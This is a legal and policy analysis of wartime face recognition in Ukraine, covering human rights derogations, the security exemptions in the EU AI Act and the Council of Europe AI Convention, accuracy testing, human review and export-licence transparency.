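An assessor at the Ukrainian checkpoint could first ask for the rule that lets a soldier photograph a traveller and search for the face. The rule should state who may run a search, who may be on the list, how long the army keeps the photographs, and which outsiders can see them. Outside access matters especially if the army uses a foreign company's service, because the search may send the traveller's picture to that company. A secret instruction would be better than no rule, but it would not normally meet the Convention's requirement that people can find out what the law allows.

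Necessity depends on what face searches add to the checks soldiers already make. If soldiers catch nearly every infiltrator by checking documents and asking questions, it is hard to show that the situation strictly requires a search that wrongly flags 30 people a day. The answer may differ between a bridge near the front and a railway station 800 kilometres away, and can differ between two searches in the same office. Ukrainian investigators' Clearview searches for drug dealers, for example, had nothing to do with the war, so they should meet the ordinary peacetime standard even under martial law.

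An assessor should ask when the permission for face searches expires, because emergencies can last for decades. When Israel ratified the Covenant in 1991, it derogated from the right to liberty because of an emergency it had declared in 1948. Ukraine's 90-day renewals could supply the fixed trigger for reassessment that HUDERIA lacks. Before each renewal, the army could count its searches, the detentions that followed and the matches that proved wrong, and then decide whether to continue.

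Checkpoint scans can discriminate if the software makes more false matches for some groups than for others, or if soldiers mostly scan people who speak Russian or whose papers come from occupied towns. The Covenant's ban covers measures that discriminate "solely" on certain grounds, including language, so an officer could answer that he chose people because of the route they had taken, not their language. The Convention's general ban on discrimination is broader, and Ukraine stopped derogating from it in April 2024. To judge the officer's answer, an assessor would need to know who passed through the checkpoint and whom the soldiers scanned.

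Detainees need evidence to obtain a remedy, but keeping that evidence can conflict with privacy. Deleting photographs quickly protects the thousands of travellers who match nobody, but it may also destroy the only proof that the software misidentified a detainee. The army could delete unmatched photographs the same day and, for every search that leads to a detention, keep the picture, the score and the threshold until the person has had a realistic chance to challenge the detention.

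## Which uses the security exemptions cover, and what happens after the war

Ukraine's derogations should end when martial law does. The security exemptions in the two main laws on AI have no end date, because they apply in peacetime as well as in war.

The two laws are the EU's AI Act, which binds companies and public bodies directly, and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty between governments. Neither binds Ukraine yet, but Ukraine is a candidate for EU membership. If it joined, the Act would apply to its police and to any wartime software they had kept.

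### "Exclusively" in the AI Act

Article 2(3) of the Act, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 2*, contains three exclusions. The first excludes areas outside the scope of EU law and preserves member states' powers over national security. The second covers AI systems "where and in so far" as anyone sells, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It applies regardless of who does so or whether they have modified the system. The third covers systems not put on the EU market, if people in the EU use the output only for those purposes. An EU army could therefore receive a list of face matches from an ally's software without bringing that software under the Act.

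"Exclusively" is the difficult word. On one reading, a video analytics platform loses its exemption as soon as a single shop uses it, and an army with the same platform has to follow the Act too. The words "in so far" suggest instead that each use counts separately. The AI Act's *Recital 24* supports this second reading. (A recital explains a law and helps judges interpret it, but it cannot override the articles.) It deals with tools that cross in either direction:

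- If an army uses a civilian or police product for military purposes, that use is outside the Act.
- If somebody uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or police purposes, even temporarily, the Act applies. Whoever uses it in the new way must make sure that it complies.
- If a supplier sells a system for both kinds of purpose, the supplier must comply with the Act, but an army can still use the system for military purposes without following it.

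The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* take the same approach, though they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. The exemption depends on the purpose of the use, not the organisation, so a private company can be exempt when it works for an intelligence agency, and an army can lose its exemption when it does police work.

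The European Commission has not always described the exemption accurately. Its public question-and-answer page, *Scope and objectives*, says the exempt systems are those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or security purposes. That wording would wrongly require an army to comply if it bought a supermarket's platform, because the platform was not designed for war, and would wrongly exempt a police force that inherited a purpose-built military tool.

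The rule on temporary use could be awkward in an emergency. An army that used its drone analytics to find people on rooftops after a dam burst would be doing humanitarian work, and the Commission expects a compliance check before such use. The burden is probably light for software that finds people without identifying them, since most of the Act's duties concern systems it classes as high-risk, but it would be much heavier for face recognition.

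### The Framework Convention's two exemptions

The Framework Convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature treats security and defence differently. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The state is still supposed to follow international law, including human rights law, and to respect its own democratic institutions. It may also choose to apply the Convention to its security services. Article 3(4) excludes defence from the Convention and does not give states that choice.

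"Related to" is a looser test than "exclusively". On its own, it might exempt a city's whole camera system because the security service occasionally views the footage. Paragraph 32 of the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report on the Convention narrows the test by exempting activities "only if and insofar" as they relate to national security. The Convention still covers dual-use systems to the extent that somebody intends to use them for other purposes. It also covers ordinary police work, unless national security is at stake.

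Paragraph 32 may not be enough to hold a reluctant government to this. The report's introduction makes clear that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. And the sentence on dual-use systems concerns national security, while the paragraph on defence has no equivalent. A defence ministry could therefore argue that the text limits the armed forces less tightly than the intelligence services, though it would be odd if the drafters had wanted that.

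#### Who has joined

The Convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026, and no other appears to have followed. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states. Even if all four came in December 2026, a waiting period of at least three months means the Convention could not enter into force before April 2027.

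Several websites misreport the Convention's status. For example, an update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) says the Convention would enter into force on 1 November 2025 after ratifications by countries including the United Kingdom, France and Norway. The United Kingdom and Norway have only signed it, and France has not signed in its own right.

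Each state must declare how it will deal with private companies that are not acting for a public authority. Norway promised to apply the Convention's principles and obligations to them. The EU will do this through the AI Act, so the treaty may add little to what EU companies already have to do. When Ukraine signed on 15 May 2025, it promised only "other appropriate measures". Babická and Giacomin, in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, a commentary from the International Commission of Jurists, note that neither the treaty nor the explanatory report defines this phrase. The Council of Europe accepts voluntary measures, so Ukraine could probably count its HUDERIA pilot and its sandbox as appropriate measures. The Convention would fully cover a company that ran cameras for the Ukrainian police, because the company would be acting for a public authority.

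Ukraine also declared that the Convention will not apply in territory under Russian occupation until Russia's aggression has completely ended, Ukraine has regained its territory and full control of its border, and constitutional order has returned to the area concerned. This makes sense while Russian officials run the cameras there, but it is less clear whether the Convention would apply in a town that Ukrainian forces retake while the war continues elsewhere. The town would no longer be occupied, but most of the conditions would remain unmet. A government that wanted to delay applying the Convention could cite those conditions for years, even after its own police had taken over the town's cameras.

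None of this binds Ukraine until its parliament ratifies the treaty, as The Gaze's *Ukraine Signs Council of Europe’s Groundbreaking AI Convention* explains.

### One platform, five uses

Suppose the company in Brno sells its video analytics platform, with the face search add-on, in an EU country that is later invaded. Suppose also that the Convention is in force there. The table shows how the two laws would probably apply to five uses of the same product.

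| Use | AI Act | Framework Convention | Is the answer clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop looks for known thieves | Applies | The state must address the risks but can choose how | Yes |
| Police look for a burglar | Applies | Applies | Yes |
| The security service looks for a spy | Does not apply to this use | The state need not apply it | Disputed if a private company takes part |
| The army looks for targets | Does not apply to this use | Does not apply | Yes |
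| Police take over the army's copy after the war | Applies, and the police must first check that it complies | Applies, unless national security is at stake | Yes for burglars, less so for collaborators |

The company would have duties under the Act throughout, because it sells the product to civilians. This benefits the army a little, because the product it buys should have met the civilian rules before anyone adapted it for war.

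#### When a shop helps to catch a spy

The security service could ask a supermarket to search its cameras for a suspected spy. The European Commission would treat this search as exempt, because one of its examples of an exempt use is a private operator using live face recognition for an intelligence agency. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, argues that an exemption this broad conflicts with the Court of Justice's case law.

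The main rulings date from 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned British intelligence agencies that obtained phone and internet records in bulk from telecoms companies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies keep such records. The governments argued that EU law did not apply to national security. In *Privacy International*, the Court held that a state cannot make EU law inapplicable just by taking a measure to protect national security. According to Vogiatzoglou, *La Quadrature du Net* confines the exception to what governments do without involving private companies. If so, the supermarket's search would fall under EU law, and the words "regardless of the type of entity" in Article 2(3) would be too broad.

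This argument is strongest for data protection. The supermarket collected the footage as a private company, so it would have to follow EU data protection law even if the AI Act did not apply. The argument is less certain for the Act. The judges were interpreting an older law on telecoms privacy, and the EU's legislators, who do not have to regulate everything the treaties allow, could answer that they deliberately left this search out. The Court does not appear to have ruled on Article 2(3).

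#### National security or ordinary crime?

In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court also said that national security includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its people, such as terrorism. The threat must be more serious and specific than the general risk of disorder or serious crime. Citing other rulings, the European Commission adds that road safety and the administration of justice do not count as national security.

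However, EU law defines public security in similar terms, and protecting it is police work, which the Act covers. Suppose a camera picks out a man photographing an electricity substation at night. He may be planning sabotage or hoping to steal the copper. When the alert appears, the police don't know his motive, so they can't be sure which rules apply. They would be wise to follow the Act until they have a good reason to hand the case over.

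The same difficulty would arise within a single agency, Ukraine's SBU, which both hunts spies and investigates crimes such as treason. Under the Act's approach, an officer's search for a spy network could be exempt, while the same officer's search for evidence to support a treason indictment could be covered. The Convention might exempt both, because national security could be at stake in the treason case too.

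Shared alerts are easier to classify. If a shop guard and a security officer both receive an alert when a certain face appears, the system does not serve national security exclusively. The shop would have to comply with the Act for its own use, whatever the officer does with the same alert.

### The argument over blanket exemptions

Civil society groups objected to a security exemption while governments were still negotiating the AI convention. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*, a position paper from the conference of international NGOs at the Council of Europe, argued that the European Convention on Human Rights already handles national security without such an exemption. CINGO wanted the new treaty either to use the same test of legality, necessity and proportionality or not to mention national security. It also warned that countries outside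 Europe could join the treaty even though the European Convention does not bind them. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have since signed.

A comparison with derogation supports the objection. Unlike derogation, the AI exemptions require neither an emergency nor a notice to other states, and they leave less for a court to review. If a government relies on an exemption, a court can ask whether the use was for defence or national security. If it was, the court cannot ask whether the army met the Act's standards, because they do not apply to exempt uses.

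The drafters answer that other treaties still apply. In paragraph 32, the Council of Europe names the European Convention and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights among them, and holds any interference with rights to much the same test. Article 21 of the Framework Convention confirms that it takes away no existing right. If Ukrainian soldiers detained a man because of a wrong face match, he could therefore still take his case to the European Court of Human Rights, whether or not the new treaty covered the use of face recognition at the checkpoint. Babická and Giacomin, who criticise the exemptions, agree that human rights law applies to defence, and cite the rules on derogation in wartime as evidence.

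This is a good answer to the fear that the exemptions legalise abuse, but it is less convincing on prevention. A human rights case usually begins after the harm, and only if the victim knows what happened. The Framework Convention would require states to identify and document risks in advance, test systems where appropriate, and set up independent oversight, but the exemptions remove these duties in settings where a mistake can kill.

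The loss may be smaller than critics suggest, since most of the Convention's duties are loosely worded and a government could meet many of them by issuing guidance. Still, the drafters could have required defence ministries to carry out assessments while exempting them from publishing the results.

### Ukraine's cameras after the war

Ukraine will face these problems on a large scale if it keeps its wartime camera network. By around the end of 2023, the interior ministry had connected more than 8,000 cameras to a single platform, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s interior ministry integrates 8,000 CCTV cameras into surveillance network*. It planned to connect all 50,000 cameras then in place, more than 7,000 of which used AI. The minister, Ihor Klymenko, said investigators used the footage to solve war crimes, among other things.

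The camera network has both civilian and military value. Klymenko presented it as part of a safe public environment, and in September 2023 a government advisory committee included the analysis of surveillance camera footage and face recognition in its recommendations on AI for defence. If Ukraine were in the EU, the AI Act would cover using these cameras to investigate a war crime, even during the war, because that is law enforcement, but it would not cover using them to aim artillery.

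Ukrinform does not report which law authorises the platform, what its AI functions do, or how long the ministry keeps recordings. Judging by *Glukhin*, the Strasbourg court would want this information before accepting face recognition on such a network. Russian hackers may not be the only people who abuse these systems. The same report mentions that the authorities had charged the acting head of a municipal IT company in Kyiv with breaking into video surveillance systems.

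#### The recordings and the lists

After the war, the cameras can go back to recording car accidents and burglaries, but deciding what to do with the wartime recordings will be harder. War crimes prosecutors may need them for many years, including to investigate crimes by Ukraine's own forces, so deleting everything on the day martial law ends would be a mistake. But a searchable record of who went where during several years of war would also be useful to a blackmailer, or to a future government that wanted to know who had visited an opposition politician.

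Ukraine's derogation from the right to private life will not justify keeping biometric data indefinitely. Storing the data interferes with that right for as long as the storage lasts, so once the derogation ends, the state has to justify the storage by ordinary standards. In *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain for indefinitely keeping the fingerprints and DNA of unconvicted people. Most people in a wartime face gallery will have given the state less reason to hold their data than the two applicants in that case, whom the police had arrested and charged.

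One workable solution would be to move footage of possible crimes to a separate archive, which prosecutors could open only for a particular case, and to delete the rest by a fixed date. Lists of suspected collaborators need a stricter rule, because some names will have come from anonymous tips or wrong matches. The police could remove anyone if prosecutors had not opened a case against them within, say, a year. Otherwise a man soldiers held for ten minutes in 2023 might still set off alerts at railway stations in 2033.

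In an EU country, two of the AI Act's bans would also limit what the police could take over from the army. The Act bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras. The police could not use such a system to keep adding passers-by to the army's gallery. It is less clear whether they could keep searching a database the army had finished, because the ban is on creating or expanding one. The Act also bans live face recognition in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions for finding particular victims, preventing specific threats such as a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in certain crimes. Scanning every traveller at a former checkpoint to see who turned up would be very hard to fit into these exceptions.

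The bans have applied since February 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that a year later no authority had announced any action to enforce them. The proposed delay to the rules for high-risk systems became law on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the rules for biometrics and law enforcement will now apply from 2 December 2027.

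### Assessing a tool with secret records

The police may prefer the army's version of a platform to the commercial one because engineers have spent the war improving it. To check that it complies with the Act, the police would need to know what data the engineers trained it on, how they tested it and where it fails. The army may refuse to tell them because the training footage could show where its units were and what its drones could see.

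Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, interviewed people who disagree about how much this gap matters. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi thinks that checking a system when it moves to civilian use is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected the data or what they assumed. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX worries that the data may be classified, biased or taken from people without their consent. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, counters that in practice military AI already has to meet standards for procurement, certification and operation.

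If Gambula is right, the defence ministry should have test records. But the police are not allowed to read them, and a test of whether the software can find a tank under a camouflage net would not help them much anyway.

The original supplier could not fill the gap, because it would not know what the army had done to its product. Army engineers would know, but they would be judging their own work. The legal responsibility might also pass to the police. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes a product's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. It is uncertain how this would work for a previously exempt system.

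The Framework Convention would not clearly force a new assessment either. It calls for testing, where appropriate, before a system's first use and after significant modification, and a police force could argue that the handover of an unchanged tool is neither. The Council of Europe notes that the stages of a system's life, including testing, may start again when its intended use changes substantially. This better describes the tool's situation, but it appears only in the convention's explanatory report.

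A regulator with security-cleared staff seems best placed to assess such a tool. The AI Act already has a similar arrangement for certain high-risk systems that police or migration authorities develop themselves. The documents stay on the authority's premises, and only regulatory staff with the right clearance may see them. For a military tool, the defence ministry would also have to agree to open its files. The regulator could then give the police a short summary of the kinds of data in the tool, its known weaknesses and the uses to avoid, without revealing where any unit had been.

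If the ministry refused, the police could still buy the civilian version. Vogiatzoglou expects companies that serve both markets to have at least two versions, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. The compliant version may be worse at finding vehicles through smoke, but police will seldom need that ability to investigate a burglary.

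## Whether test results from peacetime hold in war

An army that buys a civilian platform usually gets the supplier's test results with it. The testing may have been honest and thorough, but it measured how the software performed in a shop, at a border desk or in a police station. A soldier at a checkpoint has less time and a dirtier camera, and sometimes has to identify a man whose face is bandaged.

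### What a safety assessment covers

A full safety assessment of a face search service would cover accuracy, robustness, security, human oversight and foreseeable misuse. Accuracy is how often the service finds the right people and flags the wrong ones. Robustness is how well those rates hold up in worse conditions, such as rain. To test security, the assessor looks for ways an intruder could steal the gallery or add a name to it. For human oversight, the assessor checks that whoever reads an alert can spot a mistake and has the authority to overrule the software. Foreseeable misuse includes any predictable use by a customer outside the intended purpose, such as a guard searching for his ex-wife.

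Article 9 of the AI Act makes much of this a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must manage risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse throughout the system's life, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. It must also test the system before sale, using measures and thresholds that suit the intended purpose. A product for catching shoplifters could therefore pass with a false alarm rate that would be too high for a checkpoint.

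Article 9 probably does not cover an authorised military customer. If the supplier sells the product for war, war is an intended purpose, but the Act exempts military use. If it sells only to shops, an army's use could count as misuse. The Act's definition of misuse, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, includes any use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. But the supplier could answer that lawmakers left military uses out, so it need not study them. It could at least state in the instructions that it tested the software only on people walking past fixed cameras in good light.

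NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, does not exclude military use. Its users assign responsibility, describe the system's purpose and setting, measure the risks, and then manage them. The framework calls for testing in conditions similar to those of actual use and for recording how far the results apply elsewhere. A defence ministry could follow it when assessing a tool for use at a checkpoint, but the framework is voluntary.

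Developers of large language models also run their own tests before release, often to check whether a model would help a criminal make a biological weapon or break into a network. These tests provide little evidence about the mistakes a model might make for an army that has a contract with the developer, such as confusing a school with a barracks in an old report.

All these methods depend on somebody stating the tool's purpose correctly. When a tool moves into wartime use, HUDERIA's review step or a weapons review could provide a new statement of its purpose, but somebody would still have to repeat the tests.

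### One million faces and 100 names

Suppose one million people pass an army's cameras in a month, and 100 of them are on a watchlist. In good conditions, the software detects 90% of the listed people and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of everyone else. In bad conditions, it detects 70% and raises a false alarm for 1%.

| | Good conditions | Bad conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Listed people detected | 90 | 70 |
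| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 10,000 |
| Share of alerts that are right | About 8% | About 0.7% |
| Share of all people classified correctly | 99.9% | 99.0% |

If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *p* the share of people who are on the list, the share of alerts that are correct is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Here *p* is only one in 10,000, so even a small *f* produces far more false alarms than correct alerts. In bad conditions, this share falls mainly because false alarms increase. If the detection rate fell to 70% but the false alarm rate stayed at 0.1%, about 6.5% of alerts would still be correct.

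An accuracy figure does not show this because it mostly counts people who are not on the list and do not trigger an alert. Software that never raised an alert would miss everyone on the list but still be 99.99% accurate, which is better than either result in the table. A supplier could truthfully advertise "99% accuracy" for a system even if more than 99% of its alerts are wrong.

False alarms also take time to check. If soldiers spend five minutes on each alert, they need about 90 hours a month in good conditions and about 840 in bad ones. They would probably start checking less carefully long before that.

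The invented false alarm rate for good conditions is lower than the rate NIST uses to rank products. According to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*, NIST's one-to-many ranking compares how many people each product misses when the false alarm rate is fixed at three in 1,000. At that rate, the army would get about 3,000 false alarms a month.

### What can break a result

Face recognition is now very accurate on good photographs. NIST's one-to-one test covers more than 350 algorithms, and even one ranked 112th missed only 1.08% of true matches on border photos at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Accuracy is also improving quickly. The French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported that its errors on NIST's test with visa and border photos had fallen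 by more than 40% since 2025.

The photos in these tests differ greatly from those taken in combat, since they show nobody running or wearing a helmet. NIST (2020) attributed its low error rates to mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Its demographic tests, updated in December 2025, search for visa-style portraits in a gallery of border photos.

#### Poor images and damaged faces

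*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) measures how poor image quality affects facial recognition errors. The researchers generated synthetic faces, degraded them with blur, low resolution, changes in light and turned heads, and searched for them in a gallery of 167 faces with open-source software. The software missed more matches as the pictures got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. False matches were generally most common when pictures were close to their original quality, although low contrast or too much brightness could also cause many.

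Smoke and cheap cameras might mainly make the software miss people. In the invented example, detection could fall to 70% while false alarms stayed near 0.1%. A commander worried about infiltrators might lower the threshold to catch more of them, and push false alarms up to 1%. Much of the fall from 8% to 0.7% would then result from a human decision, which the army could record and review.

The experiment is only a rough guide to war, because the researchers changed one feature at a time and a gallery of 167 faces contains few lookalikes. Cuellar and colleagues argue that face recognition remains more accurate than many traditional forensic methods even on the worst images. This is a fair point about police work, but a forensic examiner has more time than someone checking faces while cars queue at a checkpoint.

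*Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency show that poor quality scores do not always predict matching failures. If an army had its software automatically reject pictures with poor scores, it could therefore lose usable ones.

In 2019, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* attributed the remaining errors in face recognition largely to ageing, facial injury and poor images. Algorithms have improved a great deal since then, but war makes all three problems more common. People may cope better than software when part of a face is covered. Examiners with forensic training often need only one or two facial features to recognise someone (Breeden, 2026, *The ears have it in NIST’s facial recognition research*), but few soldiers at checkpoints have that training.

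#### Different people, and an enemy who adapts

The people passing the camera may also differ from those in the test. In one of NIST's examples, an algorithm produced about 200 times as many false alarms for women born in East Asia as for women born in Eastern Europe. The gallery contained more than three times as many of the East Asian women, but this explains only a small part of the gap. NIST warns that these rates do not carry over to other galleries. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, found that such differences persisted in the September results. An army that tested its software at home and used it unchanged on another continent could get many more false alarms.

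None of this evidence involves an enemy trying to beat the system. An intelligence service could buy the same commercial product, test its own agents against their old photographs, and send only those the software fails to recognise. A 90% detection rate would then mean little, because every infiltrator would come from the other 10%. The same service could fool an OSINT platform by planting posts that place a headquarters in an empty school.

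Damage to the network can cause errors even if the software works perfectly. If shelling cuts the link to the server, a checkpoint may have to use last week's copy of the watchlist, which would still include people the army has since cleared. As at Minab, the error would come from an outdated record.

#### Language models

Language models that summarise intelligence or suggest targets are harder to test than face recognition, and there is little public evidence of how well they do this work. In a face recognition test, the testers know who is in each picture. An intelligence analyst may never learn whether a building really was a headquarters, so testers often have no correct answer to compare with the model's. They can use old cases, but the model's training data may include accounts of them.

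A better test would use unpublished reports from recent operations, with a few false ones added. Testers could count how often the model repeats a false report as fact or leaves out the one document that contradicts the others. A model that scores well on programming or general knowledge tests may still do poorly on this one.

### How much a human reviewer helps

Suppliers often say that a person checks every match. The best recent evidence on how well this works is *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), a study sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security. In the study, 801 untrained volunteers each saw 12 pairs of faces that commercial algorithms had scored as similar. Nine of the 12 pairs showed two different people.

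The volunteers accepted fewer than 10% of the false matches from the loosest threshold range, but 21% of those from the strictest. False matches that pass a strict threshold involve people who look very alike. The volunteers also failed to recognise about a third of the true matches.

These rates give a rough idea of what review would achieve in the invented example under good conditions. If the watchlist contains only those 100 people, a false alarm rate of 0.1% means about one false match in 100,000 comparisons, which is where the experiment's strictest range begins. Reviewers would accept about 210 of the 1,000 false alarms and 60 of the 90 correct alerts. About 22% of the accepted alerts would be correct, compared with 8% of all alerts before review, but the army would miss 40 listed people instead of 10.

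These rates may be too pessimistic, because the researchers chose the hardest pairs in each range. They may also be too optimistic for war, because the volunteers had good photographs and no time limit, and did not know what the software had decided. Among four algorithms of similar accuracy, volunteers accepted the false matches of one almost twice as often as those of another, so an army that picks the product with the best test scores could get one whose mistakes its soldiers seldom notice.

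#### When people know what the software recommends

At a checkpoint, the reviewer will usually know what the software has found. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied how people respond to advice from an AI or a human analyst. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were similar in age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

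The researchers' statistical model predicted that, on the easier rounds, cadets would follow wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. This is encouraging for armies, but training may not explain the whole difference, because the cadets were better at the task before they got any advice. They got 77% of practice answers right, against 52% for the public. The cadets were also students taking a survey, not soldiers in combat.

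Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested in these conditions. That response is sensible if the claim is true, but if the software was instead tested in a civilian setting, such as a supermarket car park, the same response would lead soldiers to trust it too much.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the analysed trials. The figure probably overstates distrust. The number of analysed trials is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure may include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

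Still, ignoring a correct system can be disastrous. In 1988, the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that result and shot the plane down.

Experience with the work seems to reduce over-reliance on automated advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found over-reliance and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. A border officer with ten years' experience may therefore be less prone to over-reliance than these experiments suggest, but the same may not be true of a conscript in his first week at a checkpoint.

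Reliable software can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A soldier who has seen only correct alerts at a quiet post may be poorly prepared for the front.

### New tests, or an imperfect tool now

The case for new tests is strong because many conditions change at once and no published experiment combines them. A basic field test would be fairly quick. An army could run 3,000 people who are not on the watchlist past its own cameras. If none set off an alarm, it could be about 95% confident that the false alarm rate in those conditions was below 0.1%. It could also add 100 volunteers to the watchlist. If the software found 90 of them, the true detection rate would probably be between 83% and 94%.

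A unit might manage both tests in a few days and repeat them after changing the camera or the threshold. The tests should include civilians, because testing only young soldiers would reveal little about false alarms for elderly women. Having volunteers try to evade the software would make the tests more realistic, though a trained agent would probably still be harder to catch.

Defenders of imperfect tools reply that soldiers without software make mistakes too, and that armies seldom measure those mistakes. Suppose soldiers at the same cameras rely on instinct and stop 2,000 of the million travellers. If 20 of the people they stop are on the watchlist, 1% of their stops are correct, compared with 8% for the software in good conditions and 0.7% in bad ones. If the software replaced instinct in good conditions, soldiers would stop about half as many innocent people and catch 90 listed people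 instead of 20.

This is a good argument against demanding perfection, particularly in the first weeks of an invasion. But it depends on which column of the table describes the checkpoint, and the army needs a field test to find out. It also assumes that soldiers stop relying on instinct. If they act on both the tool and their instinct, they might stop 3,000 people.

The most useful test would compare soldiers who have the software with soldiers who don't, rather than compare the software with a person. In an exercise, an army could randomly assign similar teams to work with or without the tool, under the same time pressure and with the same mix of travellers, some on the list and some in disguise. On some days it could cut the network or supply an old list. The army would then count the innocent people each team detained and the listed people it missed.

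If the teams with software caught more infiltrators and detained fewer innocent people, there would be a strong case for using it while testing continued. If they caught more infiltrators but also detained more innocent people, the trial could not settle whether to use it, because somebody would still have to decide how many wrongful detentions are acceptable to stop one attacker.

A similar trial for targeting should count the total number of wrong strikes as well as the error rate, because software can greatly increase the number of targets. If a tool halved the error rate from 2% to 1% but raised the number of strikes from 100 to 1,000, the army would hit ten wrong targets instead of two.

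## Whether end use can be seen and enforced

A licence for police use only, a contract that forbids detaining anyone on a face search match alone, and an assessment that lapses when the use changes all depend on someone outside the army unit finding out what soldiers do with the matches. An army's test at its own checkpoint shows how well the software works there, but the supplier, the licensing authority and the human rights assessor still don't know how soldiers use the matches for the rest of the year.

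The best evidence on what outsiders can learn concerns spyware and phone interception systems. These are on the EU's control list, so a company normally has to apply for a licence to export them, and the government keeps the application on file. Video analytics and face recognition mostly need no licence, so the government usually has no file that outsiders could request.

### What the licensing files reveal

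For *Looking the Other Way* (May 2026), Human Rights Watch sent freedom of information requests to the licensing authorities of all 27 EU states between November 2024 and February 2026. It asked for the figures on cyber-surveillance exports that each state reports to the European Commission, and it asked the Commission for the same data.

| Response | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| Sent documents | Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Poland, Sweden |
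| Had reported no such exports in five years | Austria, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, and the Belgian regions of Brussels and Flanders |
| Refused or did not reply | The rest, including the large exporters Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which refused, and France, which did not reply |

Even among the seven states in the first row, some revealed little. Sweden's licensing authority had sent the Commission only one of the four required tables for each year, "due to secrecy reasons", and it gave Human Rights Watch the same tables.

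Some of the refusals were odd. The Dutch authorities withheld figures although a Dutch ministry had published a version of them on its website. The Netherlands and Slovenia asked the Commission how to respond, then refused in almost exactly its words. The Commission also refused, arguing among other things that states had sent the data through an encrypted system, but encrypting data in transit is not a reason to keep it secret afterwards.

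Two disclosures allowed Human Rights Watch to connect a type of product with a destination. Bulgaria's figures on granted licences showed that it had approved intrusion software, telecoms interception systems or both for Azerbaijan in 2022. Poland had received applications only for interception systems and refused none, so its figures showed that it had approved them for Rwanda in 2023. Neither set of figures includes the name of the company, the specific product or the agency that would use it.

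#### An export is not yet an abuse

The evidence of abuse comes from other sources. Security researchers found that Azerbaijan had probably used Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, against Armenian journalists, activists and a UN worker, including during the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh. Rwanda has used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. But the figures do not show that Bulgaria or Poland licensed Pegasus.

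To prove that an EU export contributed to an abuse, somebody would have to show that the company delivered the product and that a particular agency used it unlawfully against a particular person. The licensing figures show only that the export was permitted, so they cannot confirm Human Rights Watch's claim that such exports have "likely contributed to abuses", though the claim is plausible given both governments' records.

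A licensing authority can refuse a sale without proof of abuse, however, because EU law asks it to consider the risk of repression beforehand. Poland's ministry replied that several agencies had examined the risk of misuse and found none. It is hard to see how, given what researchers had already published about Rwanda. Bulgaria's ministry replied that it had "zero tolerance for abuses" and did not allow exports that conflict with human rights commitments, but it would not discuss Azerbaijan, citing commercial secrecy. The Commission told Human Rights Watch (2026) that member states are "solely responsible" for licensing decisions.

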